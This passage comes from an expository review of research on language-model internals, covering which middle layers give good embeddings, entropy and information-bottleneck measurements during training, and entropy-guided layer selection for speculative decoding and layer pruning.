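In June 2026, a second group reported a weakness in the same middle layers. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested whether embeddings reflect a sentence's meaning or its wording. They used groups of three sentences. In one group, the first sentence describes a motorcycle parked inside a building, the second paraphrases it, and the third repeats the first with "outside" in place of "inside". A layer passes if its embeddings of the first two sentences are closer to each other than either is to the third. The group tested versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two models trained specifically to produce embeddings. When embeddings were averaged over all tokens, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers and recovered in later ones.

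Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the token at each position, and tested the embeddings on standard tasks. The probes performed worst between about 40% and 60% of the way through the models. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity also dipped or stagnated there, but those for clustering and reranking did not. The best layers were usually among the last few, but not always the last. Entropy reached its minimum and began to rise in the weak middle layers, which is where Skean and colleagues would expect the best embeddings.

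Both groups agree that the last layer is often not the best. They tested different models and partly different tasks, so each may be right about where the best layer is in its own models. If both are right, low entropy is not a reliable sign of a good layer. Further evidence comes from one of the embedding models, in which every token can attend to every other. Its entropy stayed roughly constant with depth, but its performance still had a similar valley.

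### Soft bins for large models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, returned to the information plane itself and plotted whole language models on it. Binning every unit separately, as in 2017, would take too much memory for a model with 64 layers of 5,120 units. They used a softer form of binning instead:

1. Scale every token's vector in a layer to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
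2. Draw 100 reference points at random on the sphere of such vectors.
3. Compute the cosine between the token's vector and each reference point, and turn the 100 cosines into probabilities with a softmax. A token then belongs mostly to the points nearest to it.
4. Average these probabilities over all tokens and compute the entropy of the result, H(T).
5. Do the same using only the tokens that share a label x, such as all occurrences of "bank". Averaged over labels according to their frequency, this gives H(T|X), and the difference is I(X;T).

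In spaces with thousands of dimensions, nearly all cosines between random directions are close to zero, so an ordinary softmax would assign every token almost equally to all 100 points. Conklin and colleagues prevent this by dividing the cosines by a small number before the softmax (about 0.005 for 4,096 dimensions). They average the results over all layers and express them as a share of the maximum, which is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits.

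The input to a language model is the whole preceding text, but most long contexts occur only once in a sample. Conklin and colleagues therefore label each position with its last one, two, three or four tokens. Suppose there are four reference points and two equally common words. The first word's vectors lie near points 1 and 2 equally often, and the second word's near points 3 and 4. H(T) is 2 bits and H(T|X) is 1 bit, so the layer has 1 bit of information about the current token. If the preceding token determines which of the word's two points a vector is near, the layer has 2 bits of information about the pair of tokens, and the second bit is information about context. For the vertical axis, they label each position with the tokens that follow it.

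### Expansion, then compression

The main experiment followed OLMo2 7B, a language model whose developers published snapshots from its training. On 10,000 samples of web text, the model's information about both the preceding and the following tokens first rose. Then, as next-token prediction improved more slowly, information about the current token fell while information about the next token held steady. With labels of three or four tokens, both fell. Conklin and colleagues suggest this happened because longer stretches of preceding and following text are so alike that a model can hardly compress one without the other. The two phases also appeared with 50 reference points and with two other data sets.

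The 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model behaved the same way, but the 1-billion one oscillated after its first phase and slowly moved away from the theoretical limit. Conklin and colleagues infer that a model may need a certain size to compress its training data. In the Pythia family, however, the 1.4-billion model compressed while the 6.9-billion one was still expanding at the end of training. They attribute this to Pythia's smaller training set, which had about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. If they are right, compression depends on training data as well as size.

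They then compared 47 finished models from six families on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. The rank correlations with average performance were:

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token | 0.08 |
| Second measure divided by the first ("optimality") | 0.52 |
| Information about which of two answers people preferred | 0.76 |

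In better models, a smaller share of the information was also about the current token and a larger share was about its context. Optimality did not predict how well a model follows instructions (0.07), but preference information did (0.39). Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the second result may have a simpler explanation. The preferred answers in their data were often the more correct ones, so a model that distinguishes them may just be better at recognising correct answers.

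### A revival of the bottleneck?

The curves look much like those of 2017, but they don't show the loss of information that the bottleneck theory describes. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the exact information about the current token does not fall during training. The curves instead track the information in a random assignment of the vectors to 100 points, so their fall describes how the vectors cluster by direction. Goldfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about binning in small networks. Conklin and colleagues do not claim to estimate the true entropy, and they intend their values for comparing models on the same data.

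"Optimal" is also too strong a word for what they measured. Calculating the true bottleneck curve was intractable for vocabularies above 50,000 tokens, so they assumed a straight line on which each bit about the input provides one bit about the output. They note that the true curve is generally lower. In the earlier example of four inputs with noisy labels, the input contains only 0.405 bits about the label, so a representation that keeps 1 bit about the input would have an optimality of at most 0.41.

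The line is also not a strict limit when the label is only the current token. In "salt and pepper", the model's state at "and" can contain information about "pepper" that comes from "salt". The data processing inequality would rule this out only if the state depended on "and" alone. A model could therefore in principle lie above the line, and an optimality near 1 does not show that it has discarded everything irrelevant.

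The correlations are the strongest new evidence, since Conklin and colleagues computed optimality on ordinary web text and it tracked performance on separate benchmarks. They also accounted for the number of parameters. But better models often have more or better training data, which could improve both optimality and benchmark performance, and nobody made a model compress more to see whether its performance improved. Conklin and colleagues propose using optimality to decide when to stop training or which snapshot to keep, but leave testing this to future work. They did not test Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's claim that random diffusion of the weights causes compression.

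### Choosing and removing layers

Choosing layers by their entropy before an experiment is a harder test of the measure. Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Surfing the Activation Wave* for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and a large model checks them all at once. The more guesses the large model accepts, the faster it generates text. In the EAGLE-3 method, the draft model receives the activations of three of the large model's layers. Engineers usually choose these layers by position, taking one near the start, one in the middle and one near the end.

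Goel and colleagues instead searched for layers whose activations, joined into one long vector per token, had the highest matrix-based entropy on 200 sample conversations. They then trained a new draft model for each choice. With the smaller of two limits on the number of guesses and no randomness in the output, the results were:

| Layers given to the draft model | Entropy, Qwen3-4B | Tokens accepted | Entropy, Llama-3.1-8B | Tokens accepted |
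|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.044 | 4.00 | 0.530 | 4.40 |
| Three by position | 0.441 | 4.20 | 0.687 | 4.64 |
| One by entropy | 0.469 | 4.24 | 0.718 | 4.58 |
| Two by entropy | 0.625 | 4.28 | 0.824 | 4.58 |
| Three by entropy | 0.627 | 4.29 | 0.910 | 4.59 |

For Qwen, entropy predicted the order of all five choices, and a single well-chosen layer did slightly better than the usual three. A control with three low-entropy layers reached only 4.04. For Llama, entropy correctly ranked the last layer lowest, but the usual three layers did best even though all the layers chosen by entropy had higher entropy. Goel and colleagues explain that Llama's layers resemble each other more, so the choice matters less. Even for Qwen, the gain over the usual layers was only about 2%. High entropy was desirable here, whereas Skean and colleagues associated low entropy with good embeddings, so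 an engineer needs to know what the layers will be used for to interpret their entropy.

Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *TELL-TALE*, used mutual information only after choosing which layers to remove from a model. Their method tries removing each layer in turn, permanently removes the one whose absence gives the highest accuracy on a set of test questions, and repeats this until accuracy falls too far. Removing one layer from Llama 3.1 8B raised its accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 54.9% to 59.9%. When they instead chose layers by the similarity between representations, removing two layers lowered the model's accuracy on easy science questions from 79.5% to 58.5%.

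To explain the gains, Naim and colleagues estimated how much information each layer had about the correct answer. The estimate dropped sharply at several layers, and after the removals it was higher at the layers that followed. A dip followed by a rise must reflect how easily the estimator could read the answer, as with probe scores that peak in the middle layers. Their method had removed some of the layers with drops and kept others. Removing every layer with a drop led to very poor performance, so they could not have used the estimate to choose which layers to remove.
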